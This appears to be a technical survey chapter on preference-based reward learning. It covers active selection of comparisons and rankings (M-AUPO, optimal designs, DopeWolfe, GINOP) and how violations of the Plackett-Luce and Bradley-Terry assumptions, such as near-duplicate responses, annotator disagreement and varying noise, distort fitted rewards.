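In the four-response example of Zhu and colleagues, the greedy policy failed because only one of the n comparisons tested theta1. Suppose instead that the learner chooses every comparison. Let z be the feature difference of a pair, leaving out the third feature, which is always zero. Let H be the sum of z z^T over all comparisons so far, plus a small multiple lambda of the identity matrix. The learner always picks the pair with the largest squared uncertainty,

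u = z^T H^-1 z.

It then alternates between comparing y1 with y3, where z = (1, 1), and comparing y2 with y4, where z = (1, -1). Together these comparisons determine both parameters. After 10,000 comparisons, the typical error is about 0.023 in each parameter, and the greedy policy fails to choose the best response, y4, in fewer than one in 100,000 repetitions.

### Why the uncertainty has to fall

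This works for any set of features. Each new comparison multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + u. If every z has length at most 1, the trace of H after T comparisons is at most d lambda + T, so its determinant is at most (lambda + T/d)^d. It follows that

sum of log(1 + u) ≤ d log(1 + T/(d lambda)).

When lambda is at least 1, every u is at most 1, and the sum of the u's is at most twice the right-hand side. With d = 5, lambda = 1 and T = 10,000, the average u is therefore at most 0.0076. The learner always picks the most uncertain pair, and comparisons never increase a pair's uncertainty, so at the end no available pair has a u above 0.0076. Researchers call this argument the elliptical potential lemma.

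In terms of the offline bounds, the learner has achieved a coverage coefficient of order sqrt(d) for every available pair, up to logarithms. The offline error was the coefficient times sqrt(d/n), so the error is now of order d/sqrt(T). If existing data cover the best policy with a coefficient near 1, as in the four-response example, the offline guarantee is better. The additional factor of sqrt(d) arises because the learner does not know in advance which policy is best.

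### Regret, a final policy or a known pool

The best choice of comparisons depends on the developer's goal. If real users see the responses during learning, the learner must keep its regret low. Regret is the total, over all rounds, of how far the rewards of the responses shown fall short of the best available reward. Researchers use either average regret, which counts the mean shortfall of all the responses shown in a round, or weak regret, which counts only the shortfall of the best one shown. If the learner shows the best available response with three others whose rewards are lower by 1, the round adds 0.75 to the average regret and nothing to the weak regret.

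When annotators are paid, the final policy may be all that matters, so the learner can show poor responses whenever comparing them is informative. Low regret also yields a good final policy, since a policy picked at random from those used in T rounds has expected suboptimality equal to the regret divided by T. But a good final policy does not imply low regret, as in the earlier example of a learner that compares a with b forever.

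Finally, developers with a fixed pool of prompts and responses may plan the whole dataset before collecting any labels. Statisticians call such a plan an optimal design.

### Planning the dataset in advance

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, consider a pool of prompts with K responses each. They choose how often people rank each list to minimise the largest uncertainty over all lists. For pairs, this means minimising the largest value of z^T Sigma^-1 z. The average of this quantity over the data always equals d, by the trace identity behind the earlier error bounds, so the largest value cannot be below d. They extend a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz to lists, and prove that a best design reaches exactly d and also maximises the determinant of Sigma. Li and Xu's coherence is then 1, its lowest possible value. One such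 design uses at most d(d+1)/2 different lists, which is 15 for d = 5, however large the pool is.

Sampling the pool uniformly can give much larger errors than the optimal design. In an example adapted from theirs, 999 of 1,000 prompts have two responses with features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the last has responses with features (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With 10,000 comparisons spread evenly, people judge the last prompt only about 10 times. If all the rewards are equal, the typical error in the estimated reward difference for that prompt is 0.63. The optimal design gives half of the comparisons to the last prompt, which lowers this error to 0.028 and raises the error for the other prompts only from 0.020 to 0.028.

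The design does not depend on anyone's answers. Mukherjee and colleagues count this as an advantage, because adaptive policies that explore too much can harm the users who see their responses. But a design fixed in advance cannot adjust to how close each comparison turns out to be, and closeness affects how much a comparison reveals. A pair in which one response wins 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as an evenly matched pair.

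If the learner also chooses which K responses to include, the number of possible sets can be very large: with 100 responses and K = 5, there are about 75 million. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, handle this with an algorithm called DopeWolfe. At each step it draws a random sample of sets, finds the one that would add the most information, and shifts some probability to it.

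Both papers prove their error bounds for rankings, and both bounds get worse as K grows. Mukherjee and colleagues bound the total squared error over the pairs in a list by order K^6 d^2/T. Thekumparampil and colleagues bound the total over all pairs of m responses by order m^2 K^4 d^2/T. Dividing each total by its number of pairs leaves an average squared error of order K^4 d^2/T, or a typical error of order K^2 d/sqrt(T) per pair. The same factor of K^2 appears in the full-ranking bound of Zhu and colleagues, whose analysis both papers build on, where it is an artefact of the proof. In their experiments, Thekumparampil and colleagues needed fewer rankings when K was larger.

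### How M-AUPO chooses what to rank

In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Lee and colleagues proved the first guarantee for linear rewards in which longer rankings help the final policy. In each round, their algorithm, M-AUPO ("maximizing average uncertainty for preference optimization"), receives a random prompt and a list of available responses, picks up to K of them, and gets a ranking from a person whose rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. After T rounds, it returns the policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward, without pessimism.

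The version that splits rankings into pairs scores a set S of responses by

f(S) = (1/|S|) × (sum over pairs in S of p(1-p) × z^T H^-1 z),

where |S| is the number of responses in S and p is the currently estimated probability that the first response in the pair beats the second. H is now the sum of p(1-p) z z^T over all pairs that people have ranked, plus lambda times the identity. The rule thus favours pairs whose reward difference is uncertain and whose outcome is hard to predict.

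Take the earlier example with 990 comparisons about citing a source and 10 about conciseness, where theta = (log 2, log 3). A new prompt has four responses: one only cites a source, one is only concise, one does both and one does neither. If the current estimate is correct and lambda is negligible, the terms are:

| Pair | Squared uncertainty | p(1-p) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source only, concise only | 0.538 | 0.240 | 0.129 |
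| Neither, concise only | 0.533 | 0.188 | 0.100 |
| Source only, both | 0.533 | 0.188 | 0.100 |
| Neither, both | 0.538 | 0.122 | 0.066 |
| Neither, source only | 0.005 | 0.222 | 0.001 |
| Concise only, both | 0.005 | 0.222 | 0.001 |

M-AUPO starts with the highest-scoring pair. In the example, this is the first pair, which tests conciseness in a close contest. The algorithm then adds responses one at a time, always choosing the one that raises f the most, and stops when it has K responses or when every addition would lower f. Here f rises from 0.065 for the pair to 0.077 for three responses and 0.099 for all four.

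Larger sets usually score higher because f divides by the number of responses rather than the number of pairs. For example, adding a fifth response raises f whenever its average product with the first four is more than 3/8 of the average product over pairs of those four.

The full-ranking version replaces the sum over pairs with the expected spread of the features among the responses still available at each pick. This expectation is over all possible rankings, so Lee and colleagues approximate it by simulating rankings.

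### The online update

Refitting the maximum likelihood estimate after each round would take longer and longer as data accumulate. Lee and colleagues instead update theta with online mirror descent, which uses each ranking once. For each pick, or for each pair in the split version, the new estimate is the vector v of length at most B that minimises

g · v + (1/(2 eta)) × (v - theta_old)^T H' (v - theta_old).

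Here g is the gradient of the loss for that pick or pair, eta is a step size that grows with B, and H' is H plus a curvature term for the current ranking. When the bound B does not matter, the solution is

theta_new = theta_old - eta H'^-1 g.

The estimate therefore moves little in directions that people have already tested often and more in others. The computation per round stays constant, and the algorithm stores only a d × d matrix and the current estimate. Lee and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate, weighted by H, is of order sqrt(d), up to logarithms and powers of B.

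### Why the final policy is good

The proof is for rankings and starts from the same inequality as the argument for the greedy policy under all-policy coverage, with H in place of Sigma. For a prompt x, let z now be the feature difference between the best response and the one that the final policy picks. Then

shortfall ≤ ||theta_hat - theta||_H × sqrt(z^T H^-1 z).

The first factor is of order sqrt(d). Bounding the second offline would require a coverage assumption. Here, the best response and the policy's eventual choice were both available whenever x came up. The learner did not know which responses these were, but the set it picked scored at least as high on f as that pair. The pair's uncertainty is therefore at most of the order of the uncertainty of the set that people ranked.

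The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of |S| × f(S) over all T rounds by order d, ignoring logarithms. If every set has K responses, the average of f(S) is at most order d/(KT), so the average of sqrt(f(S)) is at most order sqrt(d/(KT)). Multiplying by sqrt(d) gives the rate d/sqrt(KT).

This argument still needs p(1-p) not to be tiny for the unknown pair, since f contains that factor. In their proof, Lee and colleagues therefore divide the rounds into two groups. In warm-up rounds, some available pair is still highly uncertain. In all other rounds, every reward difference is estimated to within 1. The final policy chooses the response with the higher estimated reward, so the best response's true reward can be at most 1 higher, and the best response would win at most 73% of the time. That keeps p(1-p) at 0.197 or more, however large B is. The exponential factor then affects only the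 number of warm-up rounds, and the algorithm does not need to identify them.

### The size of the second term

Ignoring constants, logarithms and powers of B, the bound for the pair-splitting version is

suboptimality ≤ d/sqrt(KT) + d^2 exp(6B)/T.

For the full-ranking version, the second term is K^4 times larger. With d = 5, K = 4 and B = 1, the first term is the larger one only after about 16 million rounds with pair splitting and about 10^12 with full rankings. By 16 million rounds, the first term is down to 0.0006, far below any accuracy that developers would need. At realistic accuracies the second term decides the guarantee, as the number of rounds needed to bring each term down to 0.1 shows:

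| B | First term | Second term, pair splitting | Second term, full ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 625 | 100,000 | 26 million |
| 2 | 625 | 41 million | 10 billion |

The exponential factor therefore still affects the guarantee at practical sample sizes, even though it no longer appears in the long-run rate. The proof also produces a term of order 1/sqrt(T) that doesn't fall with K, because the prompts seen in training differ by chance from future ones. The stated bound leaves out this term, but the omission matters only if K exceeds about d^2.

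### The lower bound

Lee and colleagues also prove that every method, however it picks the sets, has a suboptimality of at least order d/(K sqrt(T)) on some problem. This lower bound is smaller than the first term of their upper bound by a factor of sqrt(K), so the two results leave open how much a longer ranking can help.

Tightening one loose step in the lower-bound proof closes the gap. To put an upper limit on the information a ranking gives about theta, Lee and colleagues add up a term for each remaining response at each pick, weighted by the chance that the person picks that response next. They then replace every such chance by 1, which allows the chances for one response to add up to K over all the picks. They actually add up to 1, because a person picks each response exactly once per ranking. With this correction, the information in a ranking grows at most in proportion to K instead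 of K^2, and the rest of the proof gives a lower bound of order d/sqrt(KT), which matches the upper bound. This also agrees with the earlier calculation of the information in a ranking of equally good responses. The lower bound uses nearly equal rewards, so it cannot show whether the exponential second term is necessary.

### Experiments with M-AUPO

The synthetic experiments used d = 5, 100 prompts and 100 available responses, with 20 runs for each setting. Lee and colleagues compared M-AUPO with DopeWolfe, with a method that picks sets at random, and with one that pairs the current best response with a random one. M-AUPO did best whenever prompts varied, but DopeWolfe was slightly better with a single prompt, the case it was designed for. Random sets did reasonably well except when most features were nearly irrelevant to the reward, which left few informative comparisons.

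Every method that used larger sets improved as K grew, including DopeWolfe, although its published bound gets worse with K. M-AUPO used all K places for K up to 10. When it could pick up to 50 responses, it picked 22 on average with pair splitting and 19 with full rankings. The running times for 200 rounds differed greatly:

| K | DopeWolfe | Random sets | M-AUPO, full ranking | M-AUPO, pair splitting |
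| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.3 s | 0.1 s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 5 | 150.5 s | 0.4 s | 2.7 s | 1.1 s |
| 10 | 331.1 s | 1.0 s | 6.9 s | 1.3 s |

The pair-splitting version of M-AUPO also chose better policies than the full-ranking version, even though the full-ranking estimator has a small advantage on fixed data. The two results are consistent because the full-ranking version used only five simulated rankings to score each set.

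Lee and colleagues also ran more realistic tests, using 5,000 prompts each from TREC-DL, a search dataset with 100 candidate answers per question, and Nectar, a preference dataset with 7. The features were 2,048 numbers from the last layer of the language model Gemma 2B. They took the true rewards from a separate reward model based on Mistral 7B and used them to simulate the rankings. Over 10 runs, M-AUPO again improved as K went from 2 to 3 to 5 and beat the other methods by a wide margin. DopeWolfe did particularly badly on TREC-DL, where it examined at most 1,000 sets per step.

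These tests are harder than the synthetic ones because the true reward need not be linear in the features, but easier because of how the prompts were sampled. Lee and colleagues drew each prompt's index from an exponential distribution with rate 0.1. If they used the draws directly as indices, more than 99% of the rounds used the first 50 of the 5,000 prompts. None of the experiments, synthetic or otherwise, used human rankings.

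### Regret without the exponential factor

A variant of M-AUPO can also keep regret low. It includes the current best response in every set and adds responses whose difference from it is uncertain. For rankings, Lee and colleagues prove a weak regret bound of order d sqrt(T/K) + d^2 exp(6B). When the pool is known, the algorithm can choose the prompt as well as the responses, and the bound on the final policy then holds for the worst prompt instead of the average one.

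Most earlier regret bounds are for comparisons of pairs. For linear rewards, several are of order kappa × d × sqrt(T), according to *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026). Here kappa, one divided by the smallest possible p(1-p), is about 22,000 when rewards lie between -5 and 5.

This factor should affect a successful learner only early on. As the learner improves, it compares good responses with other good ones, whose rewards are close, so p(1-p) approaches 1/4. This doesn't happen if one response in each pair always comes from a weaker reference policy. At a reward difference of 4, a comparison provides about a fourteenth as much information as one between responses with equal rewards.

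Exploratory preference optimisation, which Tengyang Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, has this weakness. It adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference model, to encourage new responses. The method needs no list of features, so it suits language models. But it compares the current policy's responses with the reference model's, and its guaranteed bound grows exponentially with the reward range. The online form of greedy sampling draws its pairs the same way.

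Lee and colleagues credit two earlier methods for pairwise comparisons with removing the factor from the leading term. The method by Di and colleagues (2024) requires the value of kappa in advance, and the one by Mingyu Chen and colleagues (2025) requires a special sampling scheme. Neither method applies to rankings of more than two items.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove the factor from the leading term for general reward functions, again for pairs. Their algorithm, GINOP, keeps the set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the two responses that maximise the sum of their estimated rewards plus the largest disagreement within this set about the difference between their rewards. This disagreement is zero when both responses are the same, so the algorithm initially picks two different ones and repeats the same response only once little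 uncertainty is left. The average regret grows like sqrt(T), multiplied by measures of the complexity of the class of reward functions. As with M-AUPO, kappa remains in a lower-order term.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as directly observed rewards. Their conclusion concerns the leading term, and the paper's constants are large. With 1,000 candidate functions and rewards between -1 and 1, a function that predicts two responses are equally likely to win, when one actually wins 73% of the time, would stay in the set for about 50,000 comparisons of that pair.

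### Seeing only the winner

Annotators can also pick just their favourite from a set, which takes less effort than a full ranking. By the same calculation as before, when K responses are equally good, the first pick gives as much information as 2(1 - 1/K) independent pairs. This is 1.5 pairs for K = 4 and never more than 2. For K = 9, the first pick is equivalent to 1.8 pairs, compared with 12.3 for a full ranking.

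The regret bound in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves* (Saha and Gaillard, 2024) fits this pattern. The learner shows K of m responses, observes only the winner, and splits the result into comparisons of the winner with each loser. The goal is to show the K best responses. Regret, measured in the weights exp(r), is of order sqrt(mT) up to logarithms and does not improve as K grows. The paper's first bound also grows with the largest weight relative to a fixed reference option. Saha and Gaillard remove this dependence from the long-run rate by estimating weights through whichever response serves best as an intermediate, which again helps avoid lopsided comparisons.

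*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, October 2026) directly compares learning from full rankings with learning from winners alone. People see the same K responses every time, so the learner chooses only when to stop. It must correctly order any two responses whose rewards differ by at least epsilon, with probability at least 1 - delta. The results cover many noise distributions, including the Gumbel noise that produces the Plackett-Luce model, and the algorithms need only an upper bound on the noise variance.

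With full rankings, the algorithm splits each ranking into pairs and stops when it has estimated every pairwise win rate accurately enough. For Gumbel errors, the required number of rankings is at most of order (1/epsilon^2) × log(K/delta), up to further logarithmic factors, so it grows only slowly with the length of the list. With winners only, the number also depends on the smallest probability that any response has of coming first, and Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence. If a response wins only once in 1,000 rounds, the winners provide very little information about it, whereas every full ranking includes its position.

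Their stopping rule is conservative. For nine equally good responses, with epsilon = 0.5 and delta = 0.05, it requires about 12,000 full rankings. If the Plackett-Luce model holds, the full-ranking estimator would need only about 100, according to the large-n formula. Much of the difference comes from loose constants, and some comes from the rule working without knowledge of the noise distribution.

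### When the rewards change

All these results assume that the true rewards stay fixed during learning. In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (March 2026) instead let rewards change arbitrarily from round to round, while people still rank by the Plackett-Luce model. The learner's regret is the best fixed response's total reward minus the learner's own. If people rank by their current rewards, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even when there are only two responses and people rank both every round.

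For example, suppose a's reward is 1 higher than b's in a random 75% of the rounds and 4 lower in the rest. Then a wins 55% of the comparisons, although b is better by 0.25 on average. The results would have the same distribution if a were always better by 0.21, so no learner can tell the two cases apart. In at least one of them, it loses at least 0.11 per round on average, however long it learns.

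Liu and colleagues prove that regret can again grow more slowly than T if the rewards change little enough in total. This condition is unnecessary if people rank all the responses by their average reward so far, as long-term customers might, and the rankings include some randomness. With almost no randomness, the rankings show which average is higher but not by how much, and regret proportional to T, up to logarithms, is again unavoidable.

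### What choosing the comparisons cannot supply

The rate d/sqrt(KT) depends on K and T only through their product, the total number of responses that people read. By this bound, longer rankings save no time if ranking K responses takes K times as long as reading one. The large-n formula is slightly more favourable to longer rankings. Per response read, a ranking is equivalent to 0.5 independent pairs at K = 2, 0.96 at K = 4 and 1.37 at K = 9, and never more than 2. When labels arrive in batches, developers can use an optimal design for each batch and update it between batches.

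Existing data can reduce the number of new labels a learner needs. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a learner that starts from an offline preference dataset, and the gain depends on the dataset's size and the raters' competence.

M-AUPO and the optimal designs also need known features. When developers train the whole network, the features change, so a direction that people have tested thoroughly may no longer correspond to anything in the new features. GINOP does not rely on linear features, but it has to search over every reward function that fits the data, which is impractical for a large network.

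Finally, M-AUPO assumes the learner is given a list of responses to choose from, but for a language model someone has to generate that list, usually by sampling from the current policy. If the policy produces a certain kind of response once in 1,000 samples, a list of 100 candidates contains one only about 10% of the time. If no list contains one, the comparisons give no information about the features that distinguish such responses, unless other responses happen to differ in the same features.

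### Offline and online guarantees compared

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Lambda is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, and N is the number of candidate reward functions. The rates are for suboptimality unless labeled otherwise.

| Result | Main assumption | Feedback | Rate | Effect of larger K | Exponential in the reward range? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline, pair splitting (Zhu and colleagues) | Data cover the best policy | Rankings | Lambda × sqrt(d/n) | None | Yes |
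| Offline, full ranking (Zhu and colleagues) | Data cover the best policy | Rankings | Lambda × K^2 × sqrt(d/n) | Worse, an artefact | Yes |
| Offline, general rewards (Zhan and colleagues) | Data cover the best policy | Pairs | Coefficient × sqrt(log N/n) | Not covered | Yes |
| Offline greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | Data cover the reference policy | Pairs | 1/n, for the penalised objective | Not covered | Yes, and in 1/beta |
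| Optimal design (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Known pool of lists | Rankings | Reward error K^2 d/sqrt(T) | Worse | Yes |
| DopeWolfe (Thekumparampil and colleagues) | Known pool of responses | Rankings | Reward error K^2 d/sqrt(T) | Worse | Yes |
| M-AUPO, final policy (Lee and colleagues) | Learner picks from a given list | Rankings | d/sqrt(KT) | Better | Only in the second term |
| M-AUPO, weak regret (Lee and colleagues) | Learner picks from a given list | Rankings | Regret d × sqrt(T/K) | Better | Only in the second term |
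| GINOP, average regret (Ben Yahmed and colleagues) | Class contains the true reward | Pairs | Regret of order sqrt(T) | Not covered | Only in a lower-order term |
| Top-K selection (Saha and Gaillard) | Separate score for each of m responses | Winner only | Regret sqrt(mT) | None | Not in the long-run rate, with the adaptive version |

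## When people do not rank as the model assumes

The guarantees so far assume that people rank as the Plackett-Luce model describes. This means that the odds of choosing one response over another do not depend on the other options, one reward function describes every annotator, random errors follow the same distribution for every prompt and at every rank, and the true reward belongs to the class of functions that the developer fits. When one of these assumptions fails, the estimators usually still converge, but the rewards they converge to can depend on which responses people compared and how the developer fitted the data. Collecting more data then reduces random error but does not correct the error caused by the failed assumption.

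### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose people are evenly split between responses a and b, and the developer adds b', a copy of b with one word changed. People who like a still choose it, so a should keep its 1/2 share while b and b' get 1/4 each. The odds of a over b then rise from 1 to 2, which violates Luce's axiom. Under the Plackett-Luce model the odds stay at 1, so a's share falls to 1/3 and b and b' together get 2/3. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *RLHF and IIA* with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: dog, cat and feline.

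How much the copy distorts the fitted rewards depends on the estimator. Suppose people rank all three responses, half of them putting a first and half putting it last, and order the two copies at random. With unlimited data, the estimates are:

| Data and estimator | Weight of a relative to b |
| --- | --- |
| First choices only | 2 |
| Whole rankings, full-ranking estimator | 0.78 |
| Whole rankings, split into all pairs | 1 |

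Only splitting the rankings into all pairs gives the same even odds as when people compare a with b alone. The full-ranking estimator puts a too low because a loses two picks whenever it comes last, and the model counts these as separate evidence although they reflect one preference. This estimator ranks b above a unless at least 5/9 of people prefer a. Using only first choices ranks a above b when more than 1/3 of people prefer a.

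Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for first choices. They assume two kinds of response and two groups of people, each of which prefers one kind and is indifferent among responses of that kind. If a language model produces the first kind 80% of the time and people choose from four samples, the fitted reward favours the second kind whenever fewer than 66% of people prefer the first. The first kind can lose even with majority support because the people who prefer it split their choices among more responses. With two samples the threshold is 50%, as it should be.

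They also trained reward models on choices between short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. All the answers were to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4 made the choices in place of human annotators. It chose an informative answer about 70% of the time, whether it was offered one or three. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the test choices, but one trained on choices from four answers predicted fewer than half. With three informative answers, each was chosen only about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the short one.

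Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might help. Pairing the winner with each loser would not help, because the short answer would win three pairs in 30% of cases and lose one pair in the other 70%, which still gives it odds of 9 to 7. Splitting complete rankings into all their pairs would give the correct odds of 3 to 7, provided that each person ranks the informative answers either all above or all below the short one.

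This experiment cannot show how often human annotators violate the axiom. The Plackett-Luce model fit 5,000 people's sushi rankings poorly, but a poor fit can have other causes. The axiom is easier to defend for pairwise comparisons, which make up most preference data, because a pair contains no third response to distort the choice. Xu and colleagues agree that the problem is not pronounced in pairs. Near-duplicates can still distort pairwise estimates when annotators disagree.

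### Annotators with different preferences

Suppose a third of annotators have a reward difference of +6 for *a* over *b*, and the other two thirds have a difference of -1.5. The mean difference is +1, and a person with that difference would choose *a* 73% of the time. But the minority chooses *a* 99.8% of the time and the majority 18%, so *a* wins only 45% of comparisons. The fitted difference is therefore -0.18, which favours *b*. The strength of the minority's preference has little effect because the probability of choosing *a* cannot exceed 100%.

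A population in which everyone had a difference of -0.18 would produce the same comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that no method can always recover even the order of the mean rewards from pairwise comparisons, however much data it has. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the error in the mean rewards can be arbitrarily large with only two annotators and two responses. Longer rankings, or several labelled comparisons from each person, can give more information because they show which preferences occur together.

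Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. If people compare all pairs equally often and each response has its own score, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the others.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They fitted a mean and a variance to each response's reward and measured how much of the total variation the means explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

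Combining helpfulness and harmlessness data also affected safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to make a chatbot produce harmful content. A standard reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52% of cases after training on helpfulness data, 4% after training on harmlessness data and 25% after training on both. A model that learned a distribution of rewards for each response and used a very low quantile of it as the score reduced the 25% to 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model trained on both.

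The case for a single reward function is that many individual differences act like random errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's deviations from the mean reward are independent and identically distributed across responses, then under mild conditions the fitted rewards have the same order as the mean rewards. The example with +6 and -1.5 does not meet this assumption. Independent and identically distributed deviations would make the difference in reward symmetric around its mean, but in the example the deviations from the mean difference are +5 for a third of people and -2.5 for the rest.

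Developers can also record facts about annotators and fit a separate reward for each group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that groups can be compared fairly only if every type of annotator has a chance of judging every comparison. This condition is stricter than requiring overlap in the dataset as a whole.

### Whether the mean reward is the right target

The mean of +1 favors a, but whether a is the correct answer depends on what the numbers represent. The model measures rewards relative to the randomness in a person's choices, so a difference of +6 may mean that the minority cares a great deal, or only that it answers very consistently. Someone who always picks the shorter of two equally useful answers has a huge reward difference but may hardly care which one they get.

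If the differences do reflect need, ignoring them can be harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Including the information would slightly inconvenience these users but greatly help the few who need it. However, a mean gives the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Two thirds of the annotators in the example prefer b, so a developer who gives each person one vote would choose b.

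Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, take the mean as the target and ask how much of it a method can lose. They assume that each person compares pairs by the Bradley-Terry model, with their own rewards between 0 and a common maximum R. A method's distortion is the best achievable mean reward divided by the mean reward of the policy it returns, in the worst case and with unlimited data. When each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

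(R/2) × (1 + exp(-R))/(1 - exp(-R)).

If a person would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, R is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. In the example with a and b, suppose the minority assigns a reward of 6 to a and 0 to b, and the majority assigns 0 to a and 1.5 to b. The mean rewards are 2 for a and 1 for b, so the best mean is twice the mean from choosing b, while the bound for R = 6 is 3.01.

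The lower bound comes from a population in which a small minority gives one response the maximum reward and the others zero, while the majority gives that response zero and the others a small positive reward. Gölz and colleagues choose the group sizes so that every response beats every other exactly half the time. The comparisons then contain no information about which response has the highest mean reward.

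### Noise that varies

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note that applying the model to annotators assumes, among other things, that the difference between an annotator's errors on two responses has the same logistic distribution for every prompt. Suppose instead that people judge factual questions consistently, with a noise temperature of 0.5, and questions of taste erratically, with a temperature of 2. Citing a source is worth 0.8 and being concise is worth 1. If people compare sources only on factual questions and conciseness only on questions of taste, the fitted values are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 1/2 = 0.5. On a new prompt, the reward model would wrongly score a wordy response that cites a source above a concise one that doesn't.

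Noise can also vary with rank. In the running example, a, b and c have weights 2, 1 and 1. Suppose annotators pick their favourite carefully but order the other two at random. The full-ranking estimator then converges to a weight of 1.59 for a relative to b, and splitting into all pairs gives 1.67. Fitting only the first picks gives the correct weight of 2, although first picks did worst with near-duplicates. A developer can test for such carelessness by fitting each pick separately. If the Plackett-Luce model holds, all the picks should give the same rewards apart from sampling error.

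Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated annotators who disagree more about some responses than others. Each response is a number between 0 and 1, which is also its mean reward. The annotators agree on the reward of responses below 0.8, but for the rest, half assign twice the number and half assign zero. A response with mean reward 0.9 then has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as one with mean reward 0.4. Standard preference learning produced rewards that closely followed the Borda counts rather than the means.

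Annotators can also differ in reliability. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) fit one shared reward and a trust value for each annotator, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. A value near zero means the annotator's choices are uninformative, and a negative value means the method treats them as reversed. For pairs, they prove that the data identify the reward up to a constant and a sign if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the method must assume that most annotators are reliable. In simulations where this assumption held, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time.

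However, the method cannot distinguish an unreliable annotator from one who sincerely wants the opposite. In the example with differences of +6 and -1.5, it could fit the data by assigning negative trust to the minority and counting the minority's choices of a as evidence for b.

The HH-RLHF results give some indirect evidence that noise varies in real data. Mean rewards explained less of the variation for harmlessness than for helpfulness, though this could also be because the responses differed less in harmlessness. The 72.6% agreement rate among OpenAI's contractors is an average over prompts, so it does not show whether noise varies.

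A flexible reward model makes the assumption of constant noise less restrictive. If one prompt is twice as noisy as another, the model can halve all the reward differences for the noisier prompt. This preserves the order of its responses but changes the effect of a given KL penalty.

### Rewards outside the fitted class

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example in which summaries need to be more concise than creative writing. In a simplified version, suppose conciseness adds 1 to the reward of a summary and subtracts 1 from that of a story, but the reward model has a single parameter for conciseness. If 80% of the comparisons concern summaries, the concise response wins 64% of the time and the parameter converges to 0.57. The model then wrongly gives concise stories a higher reward, and collecting more comparisons does not correct this. With equal numbers of summaries and stories, the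 parameter converges to zero, so conciseness has no effect on the modeled reward of either.

This is hard to detect from accuracy alone. The standard reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF correctly predicted 72.6% of new helpfulness labels. Its errors could come from a reward outside the class, too little data or inconsistent annotators.

The usual defence is that a large neural network can represent almost any plausible reward. Sun and colleagues prove for pairwise comparisons that a neural network trained on fixed embeddings learns the true preference probabilities if the reward is smooth enough, the network is suitably sized and training comes close enough to the best fit. But the guaranteed rate is slow when the embeddings have many dimensions. With 100 dimensions and their two smoothness constants at moderate values (2 and 1), the error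 bound shrinks like n^(-1/26), ignoring logarithms, so halving the bound takes 67 million times as much data. If networks learn much faster in practice, the reward or the embeddings must have some simpler structure.

### What the estimators converge to

When no reward in the class gives the true probabilities, the maximum likelihood estimator converges to the closest fit, provided that this fit is finite and unique. For pairs, the closest fit minimises the KL divergence between the true and fitted outcome probabilities, averaged over the compared pairs. If the model is correct, the fit can be exact for every pair, so the limit does not depend on how often people compare each one. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, and the estimator gives more weight to the pairs that appear most often, so coverage affects the limit as well as the speed of convergence.

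To see how large the effect can be, add a third response c to the example, with a reward of 3 for everyone. The mean rewards are then 2 for a, 1 for b and 3 for c. Suppose each person compares and ranks by the Plackett-Luce model with their own rewards. With unlimited data, a single reward function converges to these differences:

| Data and estimator | Fitted reward of a minus b |
| --- | --- |
| Pairs, only a against b | -0.18 |
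| Pairs, all three equally often | 0.18 |
| Pairs, only a against c and b against c | 1.21 |
| Rankings of three, split into all pairs | 0.18 |
| Rankings of three, full-ranking estimator | -0.11 |

The two estimators fit the same rankings but put a and b in opposite orders. With pairs, the order depends on how often each pair is compared. If the comparisons with c are split evenly between a and b, b ranks above a once direct comparisons of a with b make up more than 54% of the data. Indirect comparisons happen to give a difference close to the true mean of +1 here, but in other populations they can be misleading instead of the direct ones.

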